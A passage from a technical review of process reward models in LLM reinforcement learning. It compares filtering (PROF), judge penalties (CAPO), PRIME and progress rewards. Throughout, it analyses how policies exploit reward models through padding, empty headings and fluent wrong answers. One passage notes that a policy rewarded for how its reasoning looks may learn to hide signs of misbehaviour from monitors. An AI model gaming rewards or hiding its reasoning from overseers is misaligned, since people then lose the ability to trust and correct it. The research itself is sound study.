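Discarding the scores of wrong answers also wastes information, since some wrong solutions stay correct for much longer than others. *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps those scores but subtracts their mean, so two wrong responses that score 0.9 and 0.7 would get bonuses of +0.1 and −0.1. This centring removes any overcredit that all the wrong responses share, but not a preference for fluent wrong answers over clumsy ones.

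### Using the scores only to choose examples

A PRM can also influence training without contributing to the reward. In *Beyond Correctness*, Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025) generate more responses than they need, for example 16, and train on half of them. Their filter, PROF, separates responses with right answers from those with wrong ones and keeps the two groups as balanced as possible. Among the responses with right answers, it keeps those with the highest average PRM step score, after a penalty for having a single step or far too many. GRPO then computes its advantages from the final answers alone.

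The method has two versions. PROF-POS uses the PRM to select correct answers and picks wrong ones at random, while PROF-BOTH uses the PRM to select both. According to the paper's summary, PROF-BOTH keeps wrong answers with low step scores, but the printed algorithm, taken literally, keeps those with high scores.

Ye and colleagues tested how well the filter removes right answers reached through flawed reasoning. A Claude model judged that 26.3% of the right answers in a sample from Qwen2.5-Math-7B were of this kind. Dropping the lower-scoring half of the right answers removed 65.9% of the flawed ones, whereas dropping a random half would have removed about 50%. By the same figures, the filter also removed about 44% of the sound solutions, and about 18% of the solutions it kept were still flawed, a modest improvement on 26%. These results depend on the Claude model's judgments being right.

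The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks. In the "added" column, the reward was a weighted sum of the answer reward and the average PRM score.

| Policy | Answer only (%) | PRM score added (%) | PROF-POS (%) | PROF-BOTH (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 37.2 | 35.3 | 40.2 | 39.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.9 | 47.3 | 50.6 | 51.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 23.6 | 15.7 | 25.4 | 22.7 |

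Adding the scores to the reward hurt all three policies, especially Llama. The main PRM came from the Qwen family, so Llama's writing was probably less like its training data. PROF-BOTH also did worse than the answer reward with Llama, which suggests that filtering the wrong answers needs a PRM suited to the policy. Filtering only the right answers was safer. A version that filtered both groups at random did only slightly better than GRPO, so generating extra responses and balancing the groups might explain only a small part of PROF's gain.

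Under PROF, a bias's effect on the ranking matters more than its size. If wordy right answers score 0.001 higher than terse ones, the filter can discard all the terse ones, so the policy learns only from the wordy ones. Ye and colleagues warn that a PRM biased towards certain reasoning patterns could make the filter remove valid but unusual solutions. The damage is limited, though, because the policy can't earn more reward by raising its PRM scores.

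### Penalising the steps that a judge rejects

Xie, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *CAPO*, replace the trained PRM with a general-purpose language model of 70 or 72 billion parameters, which reads a response and lists its wrong steps. In their main setting, each token's reward is

token reward = 2 × (1 if the answer is right) − 1 × (1 if the token is in a wrong step)

CAPO gives each token in a sound step a reward of 2 if the final answer is right and 0 if the answer is wrong. Each token in a wrong step gets 1 if the answer is right and −1 if the answer is wrong. Every token in a response with a right answer therefore gets a higher reward than any token in a response with a wrong one. CAPO then normalises these rewards over all the tokens in the group. It doesn't add the rewards of later steps to those of earlier ones.

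The judge writes four critiques of each response, and CAPO combines them by a vote. Suppose each critique independently flags 70% of wrong steps and 5% of correct ones. Requiring all four to agree would catch only 24% of wrong steps but almost never flag a correct one. Requiring two of the four would catch 92% and flag 1.4% of correct steps. In practice the critiques come from the same model, so they will often share a mistake, and voting can't remove a mistake they all share.

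With Qwen2.5-7B, the two-of-four vote averaged 34.8% accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks, compared with 31.2% for GRPO on answers alone. GRPO was a weak baseline because it did not improve on the starting model, which had already been trained on written solutions and scored 31.3%. Three smaller policies gained about two points, and the best vote varied by policy.

Raising the penalty for wrong steps from 1 to 5 lowered Qwen2.5-1.5B's average across the three mathematics scores from 30.2% to 26.2%. Xie, Shi and colleagues observed that too heavy a penalty led to longer responses made of simple, correct steps, with fewer right answers.

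Even the normal penalty leaves some incentive to write steps that are correct but useless. If every response in a group is wrong and the judge flags 30% of the tokens, the flagged tokens get an advantage of −1.53 and all the others get +0.65, including those in empty restatements. CAPO handles overcredit better than a small PRM does, if the judge is good, but it still rewards useless steps on hard questions.

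### Updating the reward model during training

All the methods so far use a fixed reward model, which may become less accurate as the policy's writing changes. PRIME, which Cheng's team used for comparison, keeps updating its reward model. That model is itself a language model, and each token's reward comes from comparing it with a fixed reference:

token reward = scale × ln(probability under the reward model / probability under the reference model)

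Training adjusts the reward model so that the sum of these token rewards over a response predicts whether the final answer is right. The formula gives each token's reward.

Suppose a policy learns that empty headings earn a high reward. Its answers get worse, the checker marks them wrong, and the next PRM update lowers the reward for such responses. A fixed PRM would keep rewarding the headings. But as Cheng and colleagues point out, the correction depends on known answers. It also comes only after the policy has begun to exploit the weakness.

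PRIME doesn't solve the problem of lucky answers. A wrong step that often appears in responses with right answers will still earn a positive reward, just as it would get a good Monte Carlo label. Ye and colleagues object that rewards learned this way don't score steps accurately. On the three mathematics benchmarks in Fan's comparison, the published model trained with PRIME averages 48.2%, and Fan's own answer-only run averages 48.0%. Cheng's comparison found a similarly small difference, but it used the same PRIME scores, so it isn't independent support. In both comparisons, the training recipes also differed between the models.

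### Rewarding progress instead of correctness

In *Rewarding Progress* (2024), Setlur and colleagues proposed rewarding a step for how much it changes the chance of reaching the right answer:

progress of step t = chance of success after step t − chance of success before it

A restatement barely changes the chance of reaching a correct answer, so it earns roughly zero reward even if it is correct. Padding is therefore worthless even without a limit on the number of steps. A flawed step that a good solver can often repair might lower the chance from 0.9 to 0.6. It would pass the lenient Monte Carlo rule, but its progress is −0.3. Subtraction also cancels any bias that inflates the scores before and after a step equally, so a persistent writing style can be over-rewarded only once, at the step where it first appears.

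Progress is measured as the difference between two independent estimates of the success rate, so the sampling error that makes soft Monte Carlo labels imprecise enters twice. With eight completions per estimate and a success rate near 50%, the difference has a typical error of about 25 percentage points. Many useful steps change the success rate by less than that. A trained model can average out some of the noise, but it can also learn the biases of the model that wrote the completions.

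Setlur et al. measure a step's progress by how much it changes a model's chance of reaching the right answer, and the choice of that model matters. A very strong model succeeds from almost any step and a very weak one fails from every step, so with either, no step seems to make a difference. Using the policy itself adds little, because an ordinary advantage already estimates the change in its expected success, so they use a separate model.

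Training must also credit each step with only its own change in score. If it sums the changes over the rest of the response, the intermediate scores cancel and leave only the last score minus the score before the current step, which is close to an outcome reward with a baseline. In the face-mask solution, the claim about "2 days in a day" hardly changes the chance of answering 12, so its progress reward is near zero and training neither encourages nor discourages it.

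### Leaving the reasoning unscored

A developer can avoid these biases in training by never scoring the reasoning text. OpenAI describes this as its practice in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026). One argument for the practice is that people and monitoring systems read a model's reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, and a policy rewarded for how its reasoning looks may learn to hide those signs.

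Sullivan and Koller showed that even without a grader, steps can get different amounts of credit when several responses share an opening. But once a response diverges from all the others, every later step gets that response's own reward.

What developers give up is any direct pressure against bad reasoning that reaches a right answer. Ye and colleagues put this in a simple formula. If a policy reasons soundly with probability a, and flawed reasoning still gives the right answer with probability ε, the expected reward is roughly

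a + ε(1 − a)

With a = 0.6 and ε = 0.2, the reward is 0.68, of which 0.08 comes from lucky answers. The policy can raise its reward by reasoning better or by guessing better, and the answer check does not distinguish between them.

An experiment in *PRIME* (2026), a benchmark unrelated to the training method of the same name, suggests that rewarding only the final answer can give up a substantial gain in accuracy. When the reward also took into account the validity of the reasoning, as judged by GPT-OSS-120B, average accuracy rose from 37.1% to 41.7% for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and from 43.2% to 47.1% for a 14-billion-parameter one. The judge was far larger than either trained model, so a developer training a model as capable as the best available judge might gain much less.

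The effect on reasoning was smaller in Ye's experiments. A Claude model found flawed reasoning in 8% of the correct answers from a policy trained on answers alone, and in 6% of those from a policy trained with PROF. The figure for the untrained model was 26%, but it comes from a different sample, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Training on answers alone seems to account for most of it.
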